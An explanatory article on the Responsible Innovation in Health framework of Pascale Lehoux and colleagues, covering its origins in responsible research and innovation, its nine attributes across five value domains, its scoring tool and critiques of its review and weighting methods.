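# The Responsible Innovation in Health Framework of Pascale Lehoux and Colleagues

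## What is Responsible Innovation in Health, and what problem was it meant to solve?

Responsible Innovation in Health (RIH) is a framework for judging whether a health innovation, such as a device, an app or a new way of organizing care, serves populations and health systems fairly and sustainably. In *Introducing responsible innovation in health*, Silva, Lehoux and colleagues (2018) named five kinds of value (population health, health system, economic, organizational and environmental) and divided them into nine attributes. They wrote mainly for public bodies that influence which innovations are developed: agencies that fund health research, public venture capital funds, incubators, and the technology transfer offices that bring university inventions to market. They also wrote for officials who decide what a health system buys or reimburses.

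Hudson Pacifico Silva, the first author, worked at the Université de Montréal, as did Pascale Lehoux and Jean-Louis Denis. Fiona Miller was at the University of Toronto. Lehoux led In Fieri, the seven-year research program behind the paper, with funding from the Canadian Institutes of Health Research. According to her Canadian Academy of Health Sciences biography, she has a bachelor's degree in industrial design and a doctorate in public health, and has been an academic at Montréal since 1998. In August 2023 she became Scientific Vice-President of INESSS, the Quebec agency that assesses health technologies.

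### Technologies that work, in systems that struggle

The framework responds to the complaint that the usual ways of financing, developing and selling health technology make health systems less fair and harder to sustain. *HTA responsiveness to today's challenges to health systems* (Lehoux, Ganache and colleagues, 2025) gives the most recent account of how this happens. Many new technologies are tools for medical specialists, who are scarce and work mostly in large hospitals, so people who live far from one benefit less. The same equipment needs technicians, engineers and trained nurses, who must keep up with every update, which worsens staff shortages. Prices also strain public budgets, with some gene therapies costing two million US dollars per patient. Health care pollutes too, and medical devices account for 13.2% of the sector's greenhouse gas emissions, according to a study that Lehoux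 and colleagues cite.

Each of these products may work well for the patient who receives it, but they do damage as they accumulate, which the usual safeguards don't address. Regulators check safety and effectiveness, and professional codes govern how clinicians behave, but both take effect when a product is close to use and its developer can hardly change it. Silva and colleagues wanted an approach that would take effect earlier.

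### What the authors took from RRI

Lehoux and colleagues started from responsible research and innovation (RRI), a research and policy movement that seeks to align science and innovation with societal values from an early stage. RRI grew out of older work on the social effects of technology, including the programs on ethical, legal and social issues that accompanied genetics in the 1990s. It spread quickly after 2009 and became part of Horizon 2020, the European Union's research program for 2014 to 2020.

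Stilgoe, Owen and Macnaghten (2013), in *Developing a framework for responsible innovation*, gave the movement one of its standard descriptions, built on four processes: anticipation, reflexivity, inclusion and responsiveness. Lehoux had already co-written a 2016 paper that tested this framework empirically on medical innovation, as Fondazione Bassetti, an Italian foundation, notes in its account of the team's work. Lehoux, Roncarolo and colleagues (2018), in *What Health System Challenges Should Responsible Innovation in Health Address?*, restate what the four processes mean for health care:

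- Anticipation means studying the places where people will use an innovation, to spot both openings for it and the social, ethical and political risks it may bring.
- Reflexivity means examining the values built into an innovation. In health, this includes reconciling the values of the businesses that make products with those of the services that use them.
- Inclusion means bringing professionals, patients and wider publics into development.
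- Responsiveness means changing course as new knowledge, norms and rules emerge.

RRI scholars disagree about what makes innovation responsible. On a process view, a team innovates responsibly if it follows good procedures throughout its work. On a product view, people first agree on norms and then ask whether the technology itself has the right features, such as being sustainable and ethically acceptable. Most of the RRI literature leans toward the process view. Silva and colleagues wanted to combine the two, and they agreed with critics of RRI that consulting stakeholders does not guarantee a responsible result. For example, a developer can consult every stakeholder and still produce a device that few hospitals can afford.

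### Why RRI was not enough for health

Lehoux and colleagues had two criticisms of RRI. The first was that its principles were generic, meant for transport and agriculture as much as for medicine, so they left out health-specific matters such as the burden of disease in a region or the level of care a technology requires. The second was that RRI offered little guidance on commerce. Only 10% of the people involved in RRI had a business affiliation, according to a mapping that Silva and colleagues cite, and about 8% of participants at a major RRI conference in Brussels in January 2016 came from industry. The explanations they collected for this included that RRI was hard to distinguish from related ideas such as social innovation and open innovation, and that its proponents had worked mostly with publicly funded research and neglected later stages such as commercialization. This is a serious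 gap in medicine because new technologies often need heavy private investment and industrial know-how.

Silva and colleagues therefore added the organization as a third thing to assess, alongside the process and the product. In one of their examples, a social enterprise gives menstrual cups to young women in developing countries through local partners and a "buy one, give one" scheme. The cup costs more at first than disposable products but lasts up to ten years, which makes it about 95% cheaper in the long run. An identical cup at full price would do much less for a woman who cannot pay the initial cost. Assessing only the cup's design and the way its designers worked would miss that difference.

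RRI originated in Europe, and some scholars had warned that exporting it to poorer countries could amount to "intellectual neo-colonisation". Silva and colleagues answered that they had designed RIH with low-resource settings in mind, but conceded that some countries might find it hard to adapt.

### The definition, and the difference from HTA

Silva and colleagues define RIH as a collaborative effort in which the people who design, finance, produce, distribute, use and discard a solution commit to spelling out and meeting a set of ethical, economic, social and environmental requirements, so that the solution addresses the needs of health systems sustainably. Silva and colleagues use the term "sociotechnical solutions" because even a scalpel needs people and other equipment to be useful, and because some solutions to ill health lie outside medicine, in areas such as education or employment.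 Buttigieg (2019), in *Innovation Strategies and Health System Guiding Principles to Address Equity and Sustainability*, remarked that innovators would find the definition difficult to satisfy in full.

RIH overlaps with health technology assessment (HTA), the systematic evaluation of a health technology's benefits, costs and wider effects to inform decisions on its use or funding. The main difference is timing. HTA analysts usually compare costs and consequences once a product is ready for the market, to help a payer decide whether to reimburse it. RIH is meant to be used earlier, before investors and entrepreneurs commit to a particular solution. It also considers the manufacturer's priorities, which HTA often overlooks.

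RIH and health technology assessment (HTA) are complementary, and they overlap. Some HTA agencies already carry out early assessments, and many consider ethical and social issues. RIH also relies on the kind of evidence that assessors use, since Silva and colleagues exclude any innovation without proof of safety and effectiveness. Lehoux and colleagues, writing from INESSS, argued in 2025 that HTA agencies have worked hard to keep up with the speed of innovation and should now also pay attention to its direction.

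### How the authors built the framework

Silva and colleagues alternated between theory and examples. They drew a preliminary list of attributes from RRI, from health research (HTA, health economics, the social determinants of health) and from writing on start-ups, business models and low-cost innovation. They then searched social media, specialized directories and websites for real innovations that might qualify as responsible, to check whether the concepts fitted them. The inventory contained approximately 100 innovations according to the 2018 paper, and 105 according to Silva and Lehoux (2020) in *Advancing health equity and sustainability*. Besides the menstrual cup, it included prosthetic hands and arms that volunteers 3D-print free of charge, and a hand-powered nebulizer for places without reliable electricity. Finally, an international panel of experts commented on the draft scoring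 tool in a 2017 Delphi study (a survey in repeated rounds), and Silva and colleagues revised the framework in response.

The team selected the inventory's examples using preliminary criteria that included health relevance and subsidiarity, the principle that care should take place at the most local level able to provide it safely. Both ideas reappear in the finished framework, so the examples could help the team refine its concepts but could not independently show that these were the right ones.

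### What health systems need from innovation

Lehoux and colleagues conducted a scoping review to establish what health systems need, so that innovation could serve them. A scoping review maps the published research on a broad question, usually without grading the quality of each study. Theirs appeared online in November 2018 and in a journal issue in 2019. They searched eight databases for peer-reviewed articles published from January 2000 to April 2016 on the needs and challenges of health systems. The 254 articles they analyzed covered 99 countries, and from these they identified 1,391 challenges.

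The team put each challenge into one of eight categories and grouped countries by the Human Development Index (HDI), a United Nations measure that combines life expectancy, schooling and income. The table shows the percentage of challenges in each category.

| Category | Low HDI | Medium HDI | High HDI | Very high HDI | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Service delivery | 15 | 18 | 26 | 29 | 25 |
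| Human resources | 30 | 28 | 22 | 18 | 23 |
| Leadership and governance | 22 | 27 | 20 | 20 | 21 |
| Finances | 6 | 5 | 9 | 9 | 8 |
| Infrastructure and supplies | 11 | 9 | 8 | 7 | 8 |
| Knowledge and information | 11 | 5 | 4 | 7 | 7 |
| Principles and values | 2 | 5 | 8 | 6 | 6 |
| Population and context | 3 | 3 | 2 | 3 | 3 |

The most common problem in service delivery was access, and the most common problem in human resources was the number and distribution of staff. The articles also described how technology can make such problems worse. In Russia, district doctors lacked training in modern medical technologies, patients lost trust in these doctors, and more people went to hospital for simple care. In the rural United States, cancer specialists could see patients by video only where broadband was available. Lehoux and colleagues concluded that developers should favor innovations that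 need little training or that staff can teach one another locally, and should plan for the weak points of the wider health system as well as for the clinic.

These percentages reflect what researchers chose to report, which may not match what policy-makers would rank highest. About 60% of the articles concerned countries with a very high HDI, and nearly half of those were about the United States, so the "All" column is weighted toward the problems of rich countries. More than a third of the articles contained no primary research.

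In an earlier paper on the same review, *What do we know about the needs and challenges of health systems?*, Roncarolo, Boivin and colleagues (2017) reported on 292 articles. The later analysis dropped 38 of these because they did not fit a single HDI group.

Silva and colleagues used the review's 2017 results mainly for one of the framework's five value domains, the health system domain. They took their ideas about business models from research on social entrepreneurship, and their ideas about affordability from health economics and work on frugal innovation. The environmental domain could not have come from the review, because Lehoux and colleagues found no environmental challenges in the articles they reviewed, an absence they called "intriguing" given the carbon footprint of health care. When Lehoux listed the main challenges to health systems in 2025, she still had to take climate change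 from other sources.

### Six commentaries and a reply

The journal published six commentaries on the review in 2019. The most damaging criticism of its method came from van Olmen, Marchal and colleagues (2019), in *The Need for a Dynamic Approach to Health System-Centered Innovations*. Van Olmen had led the work on the eight-part model that the review used to sort its challenges. They doubted that a scoping review could capture society's demand for innovation, and questioned the assumption that the challenges mentioned most often are the highest priorities. Finance, for instance, may rarely appear in the articles because it depends heavily on factors outside the health system. They also objected to treating the eight parts separately, because system-level problems arise from how the parts interact. For example, an outbreak reporting tool that needs the internet will fail in remote clinics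 with poor connections, which will widen inequality.

Van Lente (2019), in *Innovation, Demand, and Responsibility*, argued that demand is never "just there" to be mapped. Dutch hospitals bought an expensive surgical robot partly to compete for status, while patients assumed that newer meant better. In vitro fertilization once seemed to fall outside a health system's tasks, but many countries now regard it as a legitimate request.

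In their reply, *Revisiting the Relationship Between Systems of Innovation and Health Systems*, Lehoux, Roncarolo and colleagues (2019) used the robot to support their own argument. They said that innovators produce such a robot when they respond to individual users and nobody has stated what the system needs. That is a fair point about the robot, but it does not address in vitro fertilization, which suggests that the needs of whole systems also shift with expectations. The reply also did not address the objection about frequency and priority.

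Van Olmen and colleagues also saw no clear reason for grouping countries by HDI, and Buttigieg wanted to compare them by type of health system, because systems differ in their commitment to solidarity and universal coverage. Lehoux and colleagues replied that existing classifications of health systems suit rich countries and would have fitted many of the other countries badly. They agreed that the role of values needed more research.

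Peine (2019), in *The Co-Constitution of Health Systems and Innovation*, called the separation of innovations from health systems somewhat artificial, because each shapes the other. Remote care services, for example, created new jobs for installers and call center staff. Lehoux and colleagues replied that they were separating health systems from *systems* of innovation, the institutions and policies that produce new technology, and that these two kinds of system developed independently and pursue different goals. Their reply clarifies their policy argument, but a practical difficulty that Peine raised remains. Developers can steer a technology most easily at the start, when they know least about its consequences, and RIH is supposed to help at that stage.

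Stahl (2019), in *Who is Responsible for Responsible Innovation?*, found the review's aggregate data too abstract to guide practice. He also argued that whether a new information system saves or wastes money depends on where it is used. If so, nobody can call an innovation responsible without considering its setting. Silva and colleagues had partly allowed for this by insisting that any judgment refer to the place where the users live. Stahl worried more that so many people and institutions shape the outcome that perhaps no one is responsible for responsible innovation. Abrishami and Repping (2019), in *Nurturing Societal Values in and Through Health Innovations*, were more favorable and endorsed the review's priorities. But they too saw a "commitment gap", and thought that developers, patients and payers had to share a task that the review gave mainly to policy-makers.

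In their reply, Lehoux and colleagues offered two pieces of evidence on this question from their own research. Canadian health innovators in a qualitative study supported RIH and called for regulations and public policies to foster it. A synthesis of case studies found that public policy can create temporary "protective niches" in which unusual innovations have time to prove themselves. Lehoux and colleagues inferred from these findings that many stakeholders feel responsible for RIH. But the innovators were asking governments to act, which leaves Stahl's question about who must do what largely open.

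## What do the five value domains ask of a health innovation?

Each of the nine attributes is a question about the product, the way its developers worked or the organization that supplies it. In 2018, Silva and colleagues gave their reasons for each question. *Fostering Responsible Innovation in Health* (Silva, Lefebvre and colleagues, 2020) presents the finished RIH Tool, which researchers use to grade an innovation on every attribute from A (a high degree of responsibility) to D (no particular signs of responsibility). The table shows what earns the lowest and highest grades.

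| Value domain | Attribute | Question | Lowest mark (D) | Highest mark (A) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Population health | Health relevance | Does it address an important health problem? | Problem in the bottom quarter of the local disease burden | Problem in the top quarter |
| Population health | ELSIs | Can its ethical, legal and social issues be mitigated? | Means to mitigate none of them | Means to mitigate nearly all of them |
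| Population health | Health inequalities | Does it reduce avoidable differences in health? | Increases them | Reduces them |
| Health system | Inclusiveness | Did stakeholders help to develop it? | No stakeholders engaged | A diverse, relevant group, a formal method, and an account of how their input was used |
| Health system | Responsiveness | Does it address a challenge facing the health system? | No specific challenge | A challenge documented as highly important in the region |
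| Health system | Level and intensity of care | Who has to provide the care? | The most specialized providers | Patients, informal caregivers or providers outside clinics |
| Economic | Frugality | Does it give more value to more people with fewer resources? | None of three characteristics | All three |
| Organizational | Business model | Does the organization seek to provide more value to society? | None of five characteristics | Three or more |
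| Environmental | Eco-responsibility | Does it limit environmental harm over its lifecycle? | At none of five stages | At three or more |

As Lehoux and colleagues stressed in 2025, a D means only that a feature is missing and does not make an innovation irresponsible. That reading fits most of the table, but it is hard to apply to health inequalities, where an innovation gets the lowest mark, a D, if it makes them worse.

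### Why the place of use matters

Assessors judge an innovation in relation to a particular place, which may be a town, region, province or country. The 3D-printed hand or arm, one of the products in the team's inventory, shows why the place matters. More than 100 free designs were available by 2018. The device is mechanical and easy to assemble, and a child can use it to hold a ball, press buttons or turn pages. It would be a large gain for a child whose family cannot afford a conventional prosthesis, but a much smaller one for a child whose insurer already pays for a more capable device.

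The other is the hand-powered nebulizer, which turns liquid medicine into a mist that the patient inhales. According to Silva and colleagues, it performs as well as an electric model and is projected to sell for less than half the price. They thought it suited remote communities where tuberculosis, asthma and other lung diseases are common and electricity is scarce. In a city hospital with reliable power, it would lose its main advantage, and staff would have to work it by hand. The nebulizer was not yet on the market in 2018, so its low price and running costs were still forecasts.

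### Population health value

Health relevance depends on how much of the illness, injury and early death in the users' region comes from the problem the innovation addresses. Assessors can look this up in the Global Burden of Disease Study, which counts the years of healthy life lost to each cause. Prostate and kidney cancer are major burdens in rich countries, and HIV, meningitis and tuberculosis are major burdens in developing ones, so the same diagnostic test could earn an A in one country and a D in another. Silva and colleagues included this attribute because many new technologies offer only small improvements over what already exists, and they saw choosing which needs to address as a collective responsibility.

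The second attribute covers ELSIs, the ethical, legal and social issues that an innovation raises. For example, an assistive device may add to the stigma of disability in some cultures, and the default settings of a monitoring device may violate privacy. Developers cannot foresee every issue, so the mark depends on whether means exist to mitigate those that apply. Lehoux and colleagues' examples of such means are patient decision aids, post-market monitoring and community programs against stigma.

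*Responsible Innovation in Health*, a handbook for innovators (Lehoux, Rivard and Silva, 2022), includes a case from Stéphane Vial, a design professor at the Université du Québec à Montréal. His Mentallys project is an app to help patients, families and clinicians find their way through mental health services. Hackers could steal the app's data, and data brokers could learn about users from unencrypted metadata or from other apps on the same phone. Many mental health apps collect data even when nobody is using them. Vial's team chose to generate as little data as possible, add strict security, and anonymize data so that a leak would reveal little. Vial describes plans rather than results, but the plans are relevant to the score because the attribute concerns whether means of mitigation are available.

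For health inequalities, assessors consider whether people's ability to benefit depends on their income, social position or capabilities. The 2018 paper called this attribute "health equity". An innovation does well if it explicitly serves vulnerable groups, such as seasonal workers, refugees, single parents, and people with disabilities or mental illness. Silva and colleagues also describe how technology can worsen inequalities. The spirometer, which measures how well the lungs work, has had a racial bias against Black people built into it. Precision medicine can add to vulnerability by increasing the number of complex decisions that patients must make.

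### Health system value

To be inclusive, developers must justify whom they involve in design, development and pilot testing, and show openly what they did with those people's contributions. The top mark requires a diverse group and a formal method. A developer who often talks with nurses and patients but keeps no record of how their advice changed the product would not get the top mark.

"Responsiveness" has a narrower meaning here than in RRI. Assessors look for a specific challenge, such as an aging population or a gap in services, and check how important it is in the region. The score therefore depends on what local documents treat as a priority, and assessors will find it hard to credit a need that no agency has recorded. This matters because, as van Lente pointed out, people disagree about what counts as good health care.

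The level and intensity of care attribute follows the subsidiarity principle, so the least specialized care that is safe and effective scores highest. Silva and colleagues included it because care that needs less labor helps contain health spending, and because care that a family doctor or a patient can manage reaches people who live far from a hospital.

This attribute can count heavily against hospital technology. Silva and colleagues gave an implantable defibrillator, which corrects dangerous heart rhythms with an electric shock, an A for health relevance and a B for responsiveness, but a D for level of care, ELSIs and business model. Proof of safety and effectiveness only qualifies a device for assessment, so it gets no extra marks for saving more lives than competing devices.

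Moving care into the home also burdens relatives, who often end up doing the work. Under ELSIs, Silva and colleagues mention the social roles expected of informal caregivers. They also use caregiving to explain why gender has no attribute of its own. Gender affects caregiving, the definition of vulnerable groups and the choice of whom to consult, so they preferred to consider it under several attributes. The same feature of a home-care device could therefore earn it an A for level of care and a low mark for ELSIs.

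In *Responsible innovation in health and health system sustainability*, Lehoux, Silva and colleagues analyzed interviews with 37 innovators in Canada and Brazil to study how innovators handle these three attributes in practice.

- **Inclusiveness:** The innovators tried to involve stakeholders early, while they were still forming the idea, and mixed formal and informal methods to suit the setting.
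- **Responsiveness:** They aimed at specific benefits for the health system but often struggled to find a place for their product within it.
- **Level of care:** They wanted to relieve staff shortages in specialized care, to extend what general practitioners could do, or to make patients and caregivers more independent.

The findings suggest that the three attributes match concerns innovators already have, and that some of the difficulty is outside innovators' control. Lehoux and colleagues concluded that health care managers should state the main challenges of their system clearly and help organize the collaboration. Because the interviews record what innovators said they were trying to do, they cannot show whether the products relieved any shortages.

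### Economic value

Frugality has three characteristics: the innovation is affordable, it concentrates on core functions and is easy to use, and its performance suits the purpose and the setting. The hand-powered nebulizer appears to have all three. A cheap device that breaks down in a humid climate would lack the third.

Silva and colleagues drew on earlier research that describes four routes to frugal innovation:

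- simplifying an existing technology, as with a portable electrocardiogram machine
- applying modern technology to an old problem, as with text messages that remind people to take HIV drugs
- using an existing tool for a new purpose, such as paper clips in surgery
- meeting a local need with low technology, as in "kangaroo care", where a parent holds a premature baby against the skin

Frugal products therefore need not be crude. A non-profit manufacturer in India, for instance, designed artificial lenses and eye drops for poor patients with cataract, glaucoma and other eye diseases.

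It can be hard to tell in advance how frugal a product will be. The 2018 paper listed 3D-printed prostheses as an example of frugal innovation. But when Silva and colleagues scored a set of tools for scanning, designing and printing children's artificial arms, they gave it a C for frugality, the second-lowest mark. They assessed the tools as well as the arm, which may explain the difference.

### Organizational value

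A business creates value by providing a good product and captures value by earning a financial return from it. Every business has to do both, but the two conflict when investors judge it by its returns alone. Silva and colleagues argue that venture capital, which seeks fast growth and high returns, tends to produce medical devices that health systems cannot afford and that add little to health. They cite a case study that followed three university spin-offs over time. The study can show how investors' demands lead to such devices, but three companies are too few to show how common the problem is.

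Charities avoid that pressure but struggle to support themselves. Silva and colleagues therefore favor hybrids, such as cooperatives, social purpose businesses and non-profits that trade. Their main example is the Aravind Eye Hospital in southern India, which provides a large part of its examinations, surgery and follow-up care to people on low incomes. Cost and distance leave these patients with little or no access to major eye clinics. Aravind gives them high-quality, low-cost care while capturing enough value to remain economically viable.

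Assessors look for five characteristics in the organization:

- a social, not-for-profit or environmental mission
- an innovation that others may freely use or exploit
- a pricing scheme that redistributes costs
- employment of people with particular needs
- compliance with social responsibility programs

### Environmental value

The five lifecycle stages are the sourcing of raw materials, manufacturing, distribution, use and disposal. Silva and colleagues included the whole lifecycle because hospitals use a lot of energy and materials and produce dangerous waste. Between 10% and 25% of health care waste is hazardous and can infect, poison or injure people. A developer can leave out heavy metals, use recycled material, cut energy use or make the product easy to reuse. The menstrual cup described earlier earned an A for eco-responsibility. Without the cup, a woman may use up to 12,000 disposable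 products in her lifetime.

Because the scale counts stages rather than the amount of harm avoided, a company that made modest improvements at three stages could outscore one that removed most of its product's pollution at a single stage. In 2025, Lehoux and colleagues called the attribute "a small step" given the research that environmental assessment still needs.

### Where the values conflict

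The handbook contains an exercise called the Responsible Design Compass, which is meant to bring an innovator's assumptions into the open. It sets two aims against each other in each domain, at opposite ends of a sliding scale. Fondazione Bassetti lists them in its review:

- **Population health:** meeting the most common needs, or filling gaps in care for individual patients, such as people with rare diseases
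- **Health system:** supporting solutions that users develop, or relying more on experts
- **Economic:** greater frugality, or leading-edge technology
- **Organizational:** a lucrative business model, or health benefits for more people
- **Environmental:** concentrating on health requirements, or taking environmental impact into account

The reviewer compared the exercise to the philosopher Jeroen van den Hoven's idea of "moral overload", in which an innovator faces more moral demands than anyone could fully satisfy. In a later chapter, Lehoux and colleagues set out three steps for handling this: find where the attributes support one another, find where they conflict, and decide on the trade-offs.

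Some of these pairs are less opposed than the compass implies. Text-message reminders to take HIV drugs are both modern and frugal, as are some uses of 3D printing. The conflict over rare diseases is harder to avoid. A rare disease usually ranks low in the regional disease burden, so a treatment for it tends to get a low mark for health relevance. The treatment may also lose marks for needing specialists and for its price.

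Silva and colleagues anticipated part of this problem in 2018. They wrote that companies neglect small or poor markets, so working on a severe rare disease or a neglected tropical disease can be a responsible way to meet needs that would otherwise go unmet. Using regional data helps with tropical diseases, which may rank high where the patients live. It does little for a disease that is rare everywhere, because the 2020 scale is based on the size of the burden rather than on whether the need is neglected. A treatment for such a disease could partly make up for this under health inequalities if its patients count as a vulnerable group, for example because of disabilities.

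Ordinary companies face a similar disadvantage under the business model attribute. A conventional firm could sell an excellent, affordable device and still get a D because it has none of the five characteristics. Silva and colleagues accept that such firms can offer valuable innovations, but think organizations with alternative models are better placed to benefit society. Lehoux and colleagues argue that a business centered on all its stakeholders is more likely to share a health system's mission than one centered on shareholders. A firm can improve its grade without becoming a charity by licensing a product freely or changing how it prices the product.

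These answers justify paying attention to the business model, but they rest on what certain kinds of organization tend to do, and an individual firm may behave differently. Silva and colleagues hoped that researchers would eventually use the framework to learn when private organizations fail to meet health system needs. To avoid circular reasoning, those researchers would have to exclude the business model marks, which already favor organizations with a social mission.

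### Using the framework to plan help for people who stutter

In *Stakeholder Perspectives on the Responsible Innovation in Health Framework*, Finlay, Lamoureux and colleagues (2025) studied which of these values people draw on when they design something themselves. They held an online workshop with 17 participants: five people who stutter, six clinicians and six health innovators. Most lived in Quebec, where public speech therapy is mainly for minors and waits often exceed a year. The participants spent an hour learning about RIH, including how its values can conflict. They then proposed features for an intervention against the stigma of stuttering, sorted the ideas into groups, and rated each from 1 to 5 for importance and feasibility. At a second workshop, they checked and adjusted the results.

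Participants produced 94 ideas, which fell into six groups, with an average rating of 4.09 for importance and 3.55 for feasibility. The gap was widest for cost and accessibility, the group with the highest average importance. Participants rated free access for everyone in Quebec who stutters 4.88 for importance but only 2.76 for feasibility, and government funding 4.71 and 2.41. They also proposed several uses of virtual reality, but rated all of them less important than keeping the intervention simple and avoiding unnecessary technology. Finlay and colleagues suggested that participants may have valued the therapeutic goals behind the virtual reality ideas more than the technology itself, and that cheaper methods might achieve the same goals.

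The study shows that a mixed group can turn the framework into concrete proposals after a short introduction. It does not show what the participants thought of the framework, because the researchers asked them to rate their own ideas, not RIH. The study had no comparison group working without the framework, so the participants might have come up with much the same list anyway. The researchers recruited through networks likely to be sympathetic, and approached some of the innovators because they had attended earlier workshops on responsible innovation.

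Even this group paid little attention to the environment. Only two of the 94 ideas dealt with it directly, one about reducing travel and the other about serving refreshments in reusable containers. The team's earlier review of health system challenges had found the same lack of attention in the research literature. Finlay and colleagues thought that clinicians learn to focus on results for the individual patient and have no standard way to weigh the environmental impact of their work. They also acknowledged that an hour's introduction may have been too short to convey the subject.

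## How is an innovation scored, and how far can the score be trusted?

Assessors score innovations in three steps. They first screen out those that do not qualify, then grade the rest on the nine attributes. Finally, they combine the grades into a score and check whether the evidence is good enough to rely on. Silva and colleagues published the full procedure in 2020, along with a test of whether two people applying it would agree.

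Lehoux and colleagues meant researchers to do the scoring, and funders, investors, incubators and developers to use the results. Assessors need training in an applied health discipline, experience of interdisciplinary research and access to scientific databases. At least two of them must discuss the evidence and agree on every grade. In Fieri, the research program behind the tool, offers an online guide to each step and asks users to complete a six-question survey about who they are and how they found using the tool.

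### Screening

Assessors begin with four yes-or-no questions:

- **Determinants of health:** Does the innovation safely and effectively address at least one factor that affects people's health, inside or outside the health system?
- **Innovativeness:** Is something about it new, such as its components, its production or the way people receive it?
- **Unavailability:** Is there still no ready-to-use version in the region where the intended users live?
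- **Corporate social irresponsibility:** Has the organization behind it acted in ways, legal or illegal, that can harm people, animals or the environment?

The innovation goes forward only if the answers to the first two questions are yes and the answers to the last two are no. For the last question, assessors look for public statements by government agencies, regulators or independent non-profits. A small firm that none of these bodies has examined will probably pass more easily than a large firm under constant scrutiny.

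The availability question is hard to reconcile with the aim of acting early. The hand-powered nebulizer would presumably have failed it in 2018, when it was not on the market. Silva and colleagues answer that "early" means any time when an assessment can still change the product, its development or the organization that supplies it. That is reasonable for prices and licensing terms, which a company can revise after launch, but less convincing for the design of a device that has already been through safety studies.

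### From nine grades to one score

An A is worth 5 points, a B 4, a C 2 and a D 1. No grade is worth 3, so moving from C to B adds twice as much as moving from D to C or from B to A. The score is a plain average:

score = total points ÷ number of attributes with a grade

Silva and colleagues divide the results into four bands. A score from 4.1 to 5.0 means that "almost all" RIH features are present, 3.1 to 4.0 "many", 2.1 to 3.0 "few", and 1.0 to 2.0 "almost no" features. They published three worked examples:

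| Attribute | Menstrual cup | 3D-printed prosthetics kit | Implantable defibrillator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Health relevance | 4 | 5 | 5 |
| ELSIs | 4 | 2 | 1 |
| Health inequalities | 5 | 5 | no information |
| Inclusiveness | 4 | 2 | 2 |
| Responsiveness | 5 | 5 | 4 |
| Level and intensity of care | 5 | 5 | 1 |
| Frugality | 5 | 2 | no information |
| Business model | 4 | 4 | 1 |
| Eco-responsibility | 5 | 2 | 2 |
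| **Score** | 41 ÷ 9 = **4.6** | 32 ÷ 9 = **3.6** | 16 ÷ 7 = **2.3** |
| **Band** | Almost all | Many | Few |

The score counts only if assessors found information on at least seven of the nine attributes and their sources average at least 2 points out of 3 for quality. Technical documents from the producer get 1 point. Reports from governments, regulators, certification bodies, international organizations or independent monitoring groups get 2, and peer-reviewed articles and systematic reviews get 3. When assessors use several kinds of source for one attribute, they record only the best. The points depend on the kind of publication, so a weak peer-reviewed study gets as many as a strong one.

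The defibrillator scored 2.3, but two attributes lacked information, and grades for them could have put the score anywhere between 2.0 and 2.9. A D for both would have given 18 ÷ 9 = 2.0, which falls in the lowest band, and an A for both would have given 26 ÷ 9 = 2.9. Silva and colleagues call the score meaningful because only two attributes lack information. They did not publish this range, which is more informative than 2.3 alone. Even 2.9 is well below the prosthetics kit's score.

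Averaging also lets high scores offset low ones. Seven As and two Ds give 37 ÷ 9 = 4.1, just enough for the highest band. If the Ds were for health inequalities and eco-responsibility, a product that widened gaps in health and did nothing to limit its pollution would still be rated as having "almost all" RIH features. An innovation with nine Cs would average 2.0 and fall in the band for "almost no" features, even though a C means a low degree of responsibility rather than none.

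### The case for equal weights

The RIH Tool resembles multi-criteria decision analysis (MCDA), a family of methods in which people judge an option on several criteria and combine the results. Health agencies use MCDA to set priorities and to assess drugs for rare diseases, and participants often decide how much each criterion counts. Silva and colleagues instead counted all nine attributes equally because they had found no strong evidence in the literature that any attribute mattered more than the others. They also thought adjustable weights would play down the trade-offs between values, and did not want results to depend on stakeholders' preferences.

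Because each attribute counts equally, domains with more attributes count for more. Population health and the health system have three attributes each and together make up two-thirds of the score, while the environment has one and makes up one-ninth. Silva and colleagues acknowledge this and defend it as reflecting the emphasis on equity and sustainability in health systems.

The choice makes little difference to the three examples. If each domain counted for one-fifth, the menstrual cup would stay at 4.6 and the prosthetics kit would fall from 3.6 to 3.2. The defibrillator, averaged over the four domains with any information, would fall from 2.3 to 2.1. All three would stay in the same bands, though the kit and the defibrillator would do so only narrowly.

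Equal weights are still a value judgment, and a lack of evidence for unequal weights does not show that the attributes matter equally. Silva and colleagues argue more convincingly that anyone can see the trade-offs because the scorecard shows every grade, but this does not help readers who see only the total.

They also say they revised the attributes to eliminate overlap, but some seems to remain. The menstrual cup's "buy one, give one" scheme makes it affordable, brings it to poorer women and redistributes its cost, so one commercial decision may raise its scores on the frugality, health inequalities and business model attributes.

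### What the experts and the raters agreed on

The team tested early versions on graduate students in Montreal before the 2017 Delphi study. According to Silva and colleagues, the Delphi panel brought together RRI scholars, biomedical engineers, bioethicists and HTA specialists. Over two rounds, they judged whether the criteria, attributes and scales were applicable, important, clear and relevant. Silva and Lehoux report that the experts made more than 300 comments and reached consensus on the great majority of items. This is good support for the choice of questions, but the study could not show whether different assessors would answer them the same way.

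Silva and colleagues tested this in early 2019 with 25 innovations, including diagnostic tests, medical devices, digital products and mobile care units. They chose most of the innovations for already showing some responsible features, and added three that showed no particular ones. Two of Silva's co-authors, Andrée-Anne Lefebvre and Robson Rocha de Oliveira, gathered the evidence in a shared spreadsheet. Silva checked that the excerpts were clear and relevant, and the two raters then graded every innovation separately.

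The raters agreed on every screening question. For the grades, Silva and colleagues used Gwet's coefficient, which corrects for the agreement that two people would reach by luck:

coefficient = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

A coefficient of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than expected by chance. The coefficient for the overall score was 0.919, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.864 to 0.973. The table gives the coefficient for each attribute and the grades the raters finally agreed on.

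| Attribute | Agreement coefficient | Innovations graded | Share with an A or B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Health relevance | 1.000 | 25 | 88% |
| Frugality | 0.964 | 22 | 86% |
| Responsiveness | 0.903 | 22 | 91% |
| Business model | 0.888 | 21 | 57% |
| Eco-responsibility | 0.855 | 11 | 36% |
| Level and intensity of care | 0.827 | 23 | 74% |
| ELSIs | 0.812 | 22 | 23% |
| Inclusiveness | 0.741 | 21 | 29% |
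| Health inequalities | 0.630 | 20 | 80% |

Agreement was perfect for health relevance, which assessors can look up in published figures on the burden of disease. It was weakest for health inequalities, where assessors have to judge who will benefit. The raters' observed agreement here was 84%, and the coefficient of 0.630 implies that chance alone would have produced about 57%. The confidence interval runs from 0.259 to 1, so the true level could be anywhere from fair to perfect.

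These percentages also count near misses as partial agreement, because Silva and colleagues used quadratic weights, which penalize large disagreements far more than small ones. An A from one rater and a B from the other counts as almost complete agreement. This suits a graded scale, but 84% agreement does not mean that raters gave identical grades in 84% of cases.

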